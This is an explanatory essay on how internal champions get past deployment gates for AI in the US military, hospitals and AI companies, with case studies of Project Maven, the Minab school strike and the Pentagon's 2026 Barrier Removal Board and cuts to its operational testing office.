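# When internal champions override deployment gates in organizations adopting AI

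## What deployment gates are for and how champions get past them

Organizations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) usually require a new system to pass a review, a test or an approval before anyone relies on it. In the US military, for example, a program manager who wants to run new software on an official network needs the signature of a senior official, who decides whether the remaining security risk is tolerable. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials. No central directory lists them, and they differ in how much they require. Some program managers and contractors therefore look for an official who has the time or asks for the least evidence. *Outpaced*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026), reports that this search is informally called "authorizing official shopping".

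The signature in this example is a deployment gate, meaning a review, test or approval that a system must pass before people put it into real use. A champion is an insider, of any rank, who takes personal responsibility for getting a system adopted and uses their influence to do it. An override is any act that puts a system into use without real approval at the gate. Approval is real if the official examines the software before signing, rather than signing the papers unread, even if the program manager sought out an official likely to approve.

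### Gates in the US military

An authority to operate is the formal government approval, based on a security review, that lets a system run on an official network. It is meant to guard against adversaries who get in through weak software, then steal data, alter it or shut the system down. Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the heads of the military services and defense agencies may operate only systems with a current authorization, and they must appoint an authorizing official for each one. That official must be a government employee, cannot delegate the decision and may revoke an approval at any time if the risk changes. Carroll explains that reviewers assess people, procedures and technology together for a particular mission, so the same software needs a new authorization when another unit uses it for another purpose.

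An authorizing official who approves a system with open defects makes a risk acceptance, a signed decision by a named official to use a system despite known, unresolved risks. For systems with a "High" or "Very High" level of risk, the chief information officer of the service or agency must first record whether they agree, and may give directions. If the department-wide risk committee above them accepts a risk on behalf of the whole department, the receiving organization "may not refuse to deploy the system". The Department of Defense recommended choosing authorizing officials from the leadership of the organizations that own the mission, and not only from information technology offices, so that they would weigh need against security. This also gives champions informal leverage, because the officials work among the colleagues who want the system soonest.

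In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for this framework, after months of vowing to "blow up" the old one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD unveils new cybersecurity risk management construct*. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* has five phases, from design to operations, and depends heavily on continuous monitoring. Automated dashboards flag a high risk, and a watch officer decides whether to disconnect the system. This shifts part of the power to block a system to after its first use. In August 2026, Carroll still described the authority to operate as the main barrier between commercial software and military users.

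Operational testing exists to catch a different failure, in which equipment meets its specifications but fails the people who have to fight with it. The U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which covers the armed forces, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether an item is effective and suitable for typical military users. Congress put a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in charge and made the office independent of the officials who buy weapons. The Director can take concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The President may remove the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

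The Director's power to stop a program is narrower than this independence might suggest. Another section of Title 10 of the U.S. Code forbids operational testing of a major program until the Director approves the test plan in writing. It also generally bars the contractor's employees from conducting the tests and rules out computer modeling or simulation as a substitute for them. A major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the testing is complete and the Director's report has reached the Secretary and the defense committees of Congress. The report must give an opinion on whether the tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is fit for combat. However, even a damning report meets the legal condition, so the Secretary can read it, attach comments and proceed. If the department sends a program into operational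 use before the full-production decision, the Director only has to report as soon as practicable afterwards. A software project too small to count as a major program can fall outside these provisions altogether.

### Gates in hospitals

A hospital divides the same work among several offices. In IT governance, the hospital's technology staff and committees decide which projects may connect to hospital systems and patient records. They look for insecure software and for tools that will not work with what clinicians already use. In procurement review, purchasing and legal staff check price, competition and contract terms so that the hospital does not pay for something that never works. Either group can refuse or delay a project. Executives, and for large sums often a governing board, can usually overrule them.

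Local validation means checking a model's accuracy on the hospital's own patients before clinicians rely on it. A model can perform well where its developers built it and badly elsewhere. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. In a widely used public collection of medical images, 80 percent of the cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, already had chest tubes in place. A model trained on those images may learn to recognize the tube, and could then miss untreated patients, whom doctors most need to find.

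Hospitals normally validate a model in stages. Analysts first run it on the hospital's own past records. Then, before any clinician acts on its predictions, they run it silently on current patients and compare the predictions with what happens. The frameworks that Hussein and colleagues reviewed mostly recommend that a governance committee of clinicians, data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient representatives oversee this process. Duke University Health System has gone further than most, with a series of checkpoints that governed 52 models when its staff published the scheme. In some proposals, specialist panels answer to an executive-level committee, so the hospital's leadership makes the final decision. Software that counts as a medical device is also regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions no hospital executive can override.

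Many hospitals have much less than this. Most US hospitals use predictive models, yet only two-thirds of them check the models for accuracy and only half check for bias. Researchers who conducted interviews at academic medical centers found that governance was well defined at some, still emerging at others, and "interpersonal" at others. Where governance is interpersonal, there may be no gate to override, and a champion would only have to persuade colleagues.

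### Gates in AI companies

Companies that build AI models review them before release to catch dangerous capabilities, harmful output and openings for misuse, which could reach a very large number of users within days. In a statement for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described two layers of review. Microsoft and its partner OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one went before their joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they set up in 2021. Staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found and how they had reduced them, including the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the model as it would appear in a finished product, where engineers could add filters and other protections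 and measure their effect.

The people who can overrule such a board work for the companies it reviews. At Microsoft, hard questions went to a Responsible AI Council under the president and chief technology officer. The two companies created the joint board voluntarily, "well ahead of regulation", so they can also change it, including the thresholds that determine which models it reviews. Microsoft at the time supported government licensing of the most capable models, which would have let an outsider refuse a license.

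Most of these gates, then, let someone senior to the reviewers overrule them, and much of a champion's skill lies in reaching that person.

### Where the idea of the champion comes from

The term "champion" entered management research through Donald Schön. In *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (Harvard Business Review, 1963), he examined resistance to innovation in business and the military, and asked why inventors in small companies, large corporations and military laboratories found it so hard to sell truly new products to the US armed forces. He concluded that a radical invention needs a person behind it: "the new idea either finds a champion or dies" (quoted in Rutten, Doree and Halman, *Towards a deeper understanding of how champions influence the allocation of resources*, 2019).

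Schön's champions treat the idea as their own and promote it "as a cause", well beyond what their job requires. *Product Champion Who Makes the Implementation of Innovative Ideas*, a Japanese review of the research, defines Schön's champion as someone who also has authority and standing, knows how to use a company's informal relationships, and has influence beyond any one specialty. An organization's formal procedures tend to favor what it already does, so someone promoting a new idea has to work around them.

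The argument is persuasive about good inventions but less helpful with bad ones, because the champion of a bad system may be just as devoted and well connected. To the champion, a reviewer who has found a real defect can look much like a bureaucrat who dislikes change. Later studies took a less heroic view of champions than Schön did.

Researchers have also never agreed on who counts as a champion. Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues found in *Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations* that some definitions exclude managers while others look for champions near the top. *Champions of Change and Organizational Development* recommends a return to Schön's original conception. For deployment gates it makes sense to include every rank, because rank affects how a champion can get past a gate. A junior champion has to persuade people or keep quiet, whereas a senior one can give orders. *20/30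 Hindsight*, a consultant's true story with the names changed, describes an analysis that recommended reworking a product's advertising before launch. The story's moral is that a model's results will not stop a program the company's president likes.

### Five routes past a gate

The examples in this part are invented.

The simplest way to get past a gate is to start using the system before review. For example, a physician might paste patients' notes into a chatbot on a personal phone while the hospital's application form is still half finished. By the time reviewers see the tool, people depend on it, so the reviewers have to decide whether to take it away, which is harder than deciding whether to allow it.

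A waiver is formal permission to skip a requirement, given by someone with the authority to grant it. For example, a general might sign a ninety-day exemption so that a translation program can run at a border post before its security review is finished. Waivers are a normal part of many gates. Congress requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to assess each year's waivers of and deviations from testing requirements, along with any concerns they raised.

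Reclassification is describing a system as something the gate does not cover, such as research, a test or a search tool. A radiology chief registers a tumor detector as a research study, although doctors on the ward act on its findings every day. Every gate is open to this because somebody must decide what it covers. Carroll gives a military example. Sensitive but unclassified data comes under stricter and more expensive security rules if the system holding it is a "national security system", and officials interpret that phrase differently. Commanders tend to regard their own systems as critical, so they can be tempted to choose the stricter rules.

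Champions can pressure or rush reviewers without removing the gate. For example, a product head might announce the launch date and give the testers the finished model on the Friday before. The review takes place and the approval may well be filed, but the testers had too little time to find much, or knew that reporting problems would hurt them. Official shopping is a milder tactic, in which the champion chooses a reviewer instead of pressuring one. Champions can do all of this without acting in bad faith. Program managers, as Carroll observes, are accountable for delivering visible capability on time and within budget, and successful security work is visible only as the absence of a failure.

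Weakening or abolishing the gate has the widest effect. For example, a deputy director who has twice lost to a review board might persuade the agency's head to make the board's findings advisory. This may be lawful, and the board may have deserved it. But the change also applies to every later system, including those the deputy director knows nothing about.

A waiver and a concealed deployment can both give the same people the same untested software. Under a lawful waiver, though, a person entitled to decide knows which requirement the system has not met, signs for it and can answer for the result. The Pentagon's 2022 framework sets similar duties for accepting risk. Authorizing officials must record their decisions, keep them available to all parties for as long as the system lasts, and tell operators about the possible effects of remaining risks. Concealment keeps someone from knowing what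 they need to know about the system. Reviewers may not know that it is running, or users may believe that it passed. A waiver that looks proper on paper can also work as concealment, if a champion got a genuine signature by leaving out a known defect. Reclassifying a system is legitimate only if the new label is true, so a study with a protocol and consenting patients is research, but the radiology chief's tumor detector is not. A lawful decision can still be unwise, because an entitled official with all the facts can release a bad system.

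### Two ways for a gate to fail

A gate can let through a harmful system. Hussein and colleagues describe an algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how sick they were, and so wrongly treated Black patients as healthier than white ones. A gate can also hold back a system that would have helped. A former intelligence officer whom Carroll quotes "firmly believed that software was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died", because fixes for known problems were waiting for an authority to operate. This is one unnamed person's belief, given without details of the incident, but the mechanism is plausible because the faulty version stays in use while a fix waits for approval.

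If the quality of the review stays the same, stricter standards let through fewer systems that should be stopped but block or delay more that should be approved. Reviewers have more reason to avoid the first error, because an authorizing official answers for breaches, while Carroll found no mechanism that holds the official accountable for delay. The program manager has the opposite incentives. Delay is also harder to document because it consists of things that did not happen. Carroll searched public and internal government sources and found no baseline figures for how long approvals take.

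A longer delay does not always mean more scrutiny. In a security firm's internal survey of 20 projects, authorization took as long as 36 months, and more than half the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to a website. Assessors are also rarely experts in all the areas they need to understand, which include new commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the approval rules. A gate that is slow for these reasons can hold up a system for a year and then approve it with a defect still in it.

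## Project Maven: a Marine colonel takes unready AI to war, 2017 to 2021

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense program that uses AI to analyze data from military drones, satellites and other sensors. It started in 2017 with software for picking out people and vehicles in drone video, and has grown into a targeting system that US forces used against Iran in 2026. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps intelligence officer, championed the project and ran it until late 2021. He sent its first software to a war zone when it barely worked.

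Much of the public record comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year for her book *Project Maven* (2026). According to Pollard, in *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, she also drew on internal documents and more than two hundred insiders and opponents. Outsiders have few ways to check her account, because the Pentagon keeps the program's budget secret and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, raises the possibility that her sources sometimes gave her a curated view. Pollard thinks the book leans at times on a familiar plot in which visionaries in the field defeat dull officials at headquarters.

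### A demonstration, a patron and a deadline

Cukor's frustration with military software began in Afghanistan. A few months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, he was working with Excel tables of al-Qaeda targets and PowerPoint diagrams of their connections. He and a young Marine took a computer server to Kandahar by helicopter, where it was useful mainly as a heater. By 2016 the military's drones were filming more than its people could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes one case in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

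Cukor, by then at the Pentagon, proposed giving part of this work to computer vision, software that learns to recognize objects in images. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Work, who approved Project Maven in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

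Work set Maven up as a cross-functional team, which brings people from separate offices together to work on one problem. Congress had directed the department to use such teams a few months earlier, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). General Jack Shanahan directed the project, and Cukor, as its chief, drove the daily work. Cukor had a patron near the top of the department and a deadline about eight months away.

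The project's public purpose was to sort through thousands of hours of drone footage. But Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. The modest public description may have helped the project, because a tool for sorting video looks less dangerous to a reviewer than a tool for choosing targets. It is unclear whether Maven avoided any particular review as a result.

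### The first use in Somalia

The armed services resisted the project at first, so the team turned to people it already knew. US Special Operations Command had an important role in the early work, according to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, and its units had already used new data tools against insurgents in Iraq. Someone on Cukor's team knew a commander in Somalia. Somalia also appealed because, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, a trial that went wrong there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". The team had its algorithms in use there before the end of 2017, as Work had wanted.

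To do so, it had to install the algorithms on old military systems that required many cybersecurity safeguards and internal process checks. Team members cut corners wherever they could, a description Manson believes was partly their own. Cukor told them not to do anything that broke the law, but he "didn't mind so much" if it broke policy.

Cukor's rule protects some gates but not others. Congress requires operational testing of major weapon programs by law, so the rule would have protected that testing. However, Maven may have been too small to count as a major program, and its secret budget makes this hard to determine. The detailed procedures for an authority to operate are in the department's own instructions, so someone who treats policy as negotiable could treat much of the security review as negotiable too.

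Manson did not tell Hendrix which tests or accreditations the team cut short. Maven's software may have run in Somalia without an authority to operate, with a hurried one or under a waiver. Work had approved a project and a timetable, but not necessarily the security risk of running particular software on a particular network. It was a risk acceptance if an authorizing official knew about the missing checks and signed anyway, and an override if the team skipped required checks without telling anyone entitled to excuse them. The talk of cutting corners suggests that at least part of it was an override.

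The objectors are also hard to identify. Cukor infuriated the services as well as critics who often worked on his own team, and Manson calls his push to use minimally tested systems in "hot wars" one of his most controversial decisions. She does not name these critics, so it is unclear whether any of them was a tester or security official with the power to refuse. The best-known protest came in 2018 from employees of Google, which was supplying algorithms to Maven. They objected to their company's involvement in war rather than to missing checks, and Google decided not to renew its contract.

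### What the software did

The first algorithms examined each still frame of video separately. They might detect a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, so the markings on the operators' screens flickered on and off. They also marked far too much. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson described algorithms that labeled trees as people, rocks as buildings and a cloud as a school bus. Their developers had started from models trained on things like wedding cakes and bridal veils. The special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it.

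Cukor's team responded by sending someone who understood the work of drone analysts. This person worked alongside the operators as free labor, persuaded them to switch the algorithms back on, and helped adjust how they used the software. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a colored blob, because a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

During a live US raid, an algorithm then detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human analysts had seen. This won over even some of Maven's skeptical supporters, and such a detection could mean life or death for the forces on the ground. But a single detection is weak evidence of reliability. Maven's detections at this stage were still wrong more than half the time, and that figure excludes the people and vehicles the software failed to mark.

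Another incident is harder to interpret. US forces were about to strike a target when a farmer walked across the field, and they called off the strike in time. The analysts took about 40 seconds to notice the farmer, much longer than the algorithm did. They caught the danger without its help, but 40 seconds might have been too long in a faster attack.

Use of Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, although many potential users remained reluctant. The algorithms now also worked on text, photographs, security cameras and footage from blimps. Cukor wanted a single digital map on which an operator could click a white dot and get its coordinates. He had hoped Google would build it. When Google withdrew, he turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Its prototype became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's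 18th Airborne Corps began testing how the system could help with targeting directly, and Maven began training models on satellite photographs. Manson told Hendrix that the technology stayed "extremely shonky" for years after Somalia.

Cukor had left by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Members of the 18th Airborne Corps went to Europe to help set up a targeting cell, where they found that the algorithms did not suit snow or tanks. They gathered more satellite images, called suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon, and had the models retrained overnight, using pictures of the long Russian column outside Kyiv. By May the corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term the Americans chose to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia themselves. The points often came with an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps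 shared 70 with Maven's help, and on its busiest day it shared 267.

These counts measure how much the cell produced, but not how many of the points were real military targets, how many the Ukrainians hit or how many the Americans would have found without AI. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that pace, the number of targets can rise without any improvement in accuracy.

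### Does a system have to go to war to become reliable?

Cukor argued that putting AI on the battlefield before it was ready was the only way to improve it, and the only way for a new generation of fighters to learn to use and trust it. He also wanted the interfaces and habits in place by the time better algorithms arrived. He did not claim that his early software was good, and he compared its reputation among others to a bag of potato chips.

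The team could have learned some of what it learned in Somalia outside a war zone. The flicker came from processing one frame at a time, so it would have appeared on recorded footage in an office in Virginia. Recorded footage would also have shown the software mistaking a cloud for a school bus. Choosing between a box and a blob required only experienced drone analysts and a screen. At first, Maven did something close to a hospital's silent trial by running its algorithms during operations without feeding the results directly into them. But the operators could see the output, and it distracted them.

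The team would have had difficulty learning other lessons at home. It found out how badly its software fitted the old systems that deployed units used. It also learned that operators would drop a tool they disliked, and that a knowledgeable colleague at the next desk could persuade them to use it again. Ukraine provides the best evidence for Cukor's side, since no American test range had pictures of that Russian column in that snow. But it also limits his argument, because more than four years of use elsewhere had not prepared the models for Ukraine, and the engineers had to retrain them on arrival. The earlier years had probably been more valuable for building a group of suppliers and officers who could make such changes overnight.

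Testing on ranges also reveals dangerous faults. Manson reports that in a trial of a different system, an autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another vessel was towing it out to sea. It overturned the towing boat and came toward the captain in the water. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures. Manson gave Hendrix another example from Afghanistan in 2001, when US forces were calling in a strike and their device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile struck the Americans using the device. A realistic test that included a battery change might have revealed the fault earlier.

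Maven did develop a testing routine. DoD OIG, which examined contracts that began between September 2018 and February 2020, found that developers produced an improved algorithm every six months. The team regularly inspected performance in each round of fielding and testing. However, these contracts began after the first deployment in Somalia. The inspector general also found that the team had not put its monitoring procedures in writing, so it could not easily pass on what it had learned. This weakens the argument that the lessons from early use justify it.

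The risk fell on people who had not chosen it. American operators had unreliable markings on their screens during dangerous work, although they could switch them off. Somalis under the drones could not, and they did not know that the software existed. Choosing a place where failure would cause little fuss reduced the political damage a mistake could do to the Pentagon, but not the harm it could do to someone the software mislabeled. Asked about consequences, Manson named only the operators' fury and their refusal to use the product, and she reported no death from these early errors. Officials have since suggested to her a better way to choose a site, based on whether a miss would hit water, as in a cleared stretch of sea, or civilians, as in a city.

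Accounts differ on how much the team thought about civilians. Cullen (2026), in *Rules of engagement*, a review of Manson's book, concludes that the team mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seems to have given civilian casualties little attention. Manson writes that Cukor wanted to stop US forces from accidentally killing civilians, allies, and each other. Cullen also reports that Cukor set two conditions for using AI in war: humans would make the final decisions about targets, and the laws of war would apply as they do to any other method.

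Cukor's colleagues also argued that waiting did harm. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in it. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Like the former intelligence officer's belief that slow software approvals had killed civilians, this claim is unverified. Checking it would require running the algorithms of 2021 on that day's footage to see whether they marked the people whom the human operators had misjudged. Cukor later spoke of the technology's "dark parts" and urged its users to know its flaws.

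### The accusation about Palantir

Some people involved with Maven accused Cukor of favoring Palantir. He had known the company since about 2009 and had helped bring its software to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks. After Google withdrew, he flew to Palantir to pitch his idea for a map. Palantir then spent six months developing its pilot in competition with other organizations, some of which dropped out. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor probably always expected Palantir to win, and she found that he spent hours at the company on Friday nights. He also advised its executives to seem less arrogant at the Pentagon. The company had a lot at stake, because its Pentagon business had been fading when it won its first Maven contract.

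Cukor strongly disputes the accusation. He says he believed in the technology and expected Palantir to deliver. He never worked for the company, and after retiring from the Marines he joined the bank J.P. Morgan. As Manson understands it, no inquiry ever upheld a complaint against him.

The most detailed account of the inquiries comes from Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, and his colleague Madeline Hart, in *AI is a tool for the American worker, not his replacement*, an excerpt from their book. They admire Cukor, and their employer profited from his decisions, so they are not impartial. By their account, anonymous complaints followed him through almost all his time at Maven. One five-page letter to his superior accused him of corruption, of awarding contracts illegally and of arranging a lucrative job for himself. Cukor told his superior that the allegations were false.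 An Army officer investigated and reported only that Cukor had failed to enforce respect for rank, which Cukor cheerfully admits. The officer passed the financial allegations to the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which found no incriminating evidence. Sankar and Hart add that critics tried and failed to have Cukor demoted before he retired.

Sankar and Hart discuss the letter's complaint about Broad Agency Announcements, a flexible route for buying research and development, but do not list favoritism toward Palantir among its charges. Cukor used this route to buy software that companies had already spent years building. They concede that the category "wasn't perfect", but argue that it let him keep changing the product while soldiers were using it. Even on their description, buying existing commercial products under a heading meant for research comes close to reclassification.

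The inspector general's 2022 report found that officials had monitored Maven's contracts within the rules. Sankar and Hart treat this as clearing Cukor's name, but the report examined contract monitoring, not how Cukor chose his vendors. It covers four contracts and one cooperative agreement, with ECS Federal, MORSE Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University. None of these awards went directly to Palantir. A 2019 evaluation of Maven is classified. The public evidence therefore shows a close relationship with Palantir and no finding of wrongdoing, but it includes no inquiry into how the company was chosen.

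### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System now serves every US combatant command and combines more than 150 streams of data. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had raised it to five thousand. Several of Maven's early staff have returned to the Pentagon, which has made faster AI adoption official policy.

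When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, US forces used Maven on a far larger scale than before. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said Maven helped them identify the most important targets and choose which weapons to use on them. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Manson cautions that AI is not necessarily the reason for those numbers. The strikes have not produced a victory, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in that article, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

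On the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. The military had not updated its intelligence record to reflect the change (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

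Reporters' sources disagree about the part AI played. In March, sources told Semafor that human error was to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The same month, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI or other technical systems were at fault. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes what three sources told CNN in July: the targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials had bypassed them for "expediency".

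Bloomberg's September investigation went furthest, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. The partisan newsletter Erfan (2026) overstated what the officials said in its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The accounts are partly compatible, since a person can approve a target that software has recommended on the basis of an old record. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Credible reporting therefore gives Maven a role in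 the strike, but no published official finding has established one.

Cukor had been gone for more than four years by the time of the strike, and nothing in these reports traces it to the checks that his team cut short in Somalia. The reported failures also differ. In Somalia the software mislabeled what was in front of the camera, whereas in Minab people reportedly skipped the step that would have shown that the site had changed. By Cukor's own argument, a mistake in the field is useful only if the people who build and use the system find out what went wrong. The Department of War OIG's newer *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* examines how the agency took over Maven and makes one recommendation, which remains open and classified.

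## The Pentagon makes removing barriers official policy, 2025 and 2026

Drew Cukor treated the Pentagon's policies, though not the law, as negotiable. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration prefers to call the Department of War, created a formal way to set such policies aside. In a memorandum, he ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to remove whatever slowed them down (Department of War, 2026). Seven months earlier he had cut most of the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

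A champion in Hegseth's position can change the gate, so he does not need to conceal a deployment or find a patron. The change applies even to systems that nobody has proposed yet.

### Who can waive what

Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, authorities to operate, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. He directed the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". The board may waive any requirement not set by an act of Congress and may escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. In a speech that month, Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

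He also set short deadlines. An office that refuses data to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. The newest commercial AI models should reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and meeting that deadline becomes a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy. Seven "pace-setting" projects, including one on AI agents for battle management, had six months to arrange a first demonstration by their users. The projects' monthly reports must focus on how fast they deploy.

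The memorandum sets no standard of evidence for a waiver, and it does not require the board to publish its waivers or to warn users which checks a system has skipped. The board could adopt rules like those in the 2022 framework for accepting risk. But Michael, who runs the board, also receives the monthly progress reports of the pace-setting projects, so he oversees the speed of the same projects that his board can excuse from checks.

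Hegseth also reversed officials' incentive to move slowly. An official who withholds data must now explain why within a week, but the memorandum does not require a comparable explanation from one who waives a test. He justified this by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "imperfect alignment", which in AI research usually means that a system's behavior differs from what people intended.

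The board can waive most of the detailed procedures for an authority to operate, which are only department policy. It cannot excuse a major weapon program from the operational testing that Title 10 requires, because it cannot waive an act of Congress.

Many AI systems also fall outside the testing statutes. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster route for prototypes and proven technology that the services can field within five years. The law does not explicitly place these programs under the Director's oversight. Staff in the Director's office told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the services could use this route to avoid testing (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). A service that did so would be reclassifying the program and would not need a waiver.

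Hegseth's department has also written new checks. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the department's components must also verify before deployment that an AI system performs well enough and that they have dealt with its risks. These requirements are sensible, but they come from an instruction, not a statute, so under the January memorandum the board could waive any that the law doesn't separately require.

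### The cut to the testing office

Hegseth had already used the distinction between law and policy to shrink the testing office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), dated May 27, he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there. He argued that these functions made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and expected to save $300 million a year.

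Counts of the earlier staff differ. The Washington Times reported 94 staff, including 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. GAO found 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

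Besides cutting the office's staff, Hegseth ended its contractor support within seven days, which disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months. He also removed the senior civilian deputies, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's. A deputy of that rank can tell a general that a program is not ready and expect to be heard. Mid-level staff replaced them, taking on the deputy role in addition to their existing jobs. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to watch, some in fields they did not know well, and GAO noted gaps in electronic warfare.

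The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. GAO found that some of the drop came from programs that had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the cut, reports that the office dropped operational testing for the Army's new XM7 rifle. Congress had created the office in 1983 partly because the M16 rifle had failed in combat.

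The legal duty to test remained. Congress had set the Director's duties in law but not the size of the staff, so Hegseth could leave the gate in place and remove most of its staff. Congress responded in the 2026 defense act by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out those duties.

### Changes to the authority to operate

The September 2025 security framework had moved much of the checking to continuous monitoring after a system's first use. Hegseth's memorandum also pushed for "reciprocity", in which one organization accepts another's approval instead of repeating the review. He wanted this done quickly for "pace-pushing leaders".

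Reciprocity removes the second review but keeps the first, so it can save months with little added risk if the first was thorough. But it makes a weak first review more dangerous, because every organization that accepts the review inherits its flaws. It also gives people more reason to shop for a lenient authorizing official, since one approval could admit a system to many networks. The new users may also work under different conditions. An approval for use in a Virginia office is little evidence that the system is secure on a tablet that an enemy might capture.

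A continuous authority to operate goes further by letting a team release updates without seeking a new approval each time. Reviewers approve the team's development process and monitoring tools rather than one fixed version of the software. This suits programs that change every week, as long as the monitoring works.

### The Army's battlefield network

The Army was already testing one such program, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), before Hegseth wrote his memorandum. The Army wants NGC2 to combine information from radios, drones, vehicles and planning software into one picture of the battlefield, with AI helping commanders decide faster. In July 2025 it gave Anduril, which makes drones and military software, about $100 million to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril boasted that it had the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

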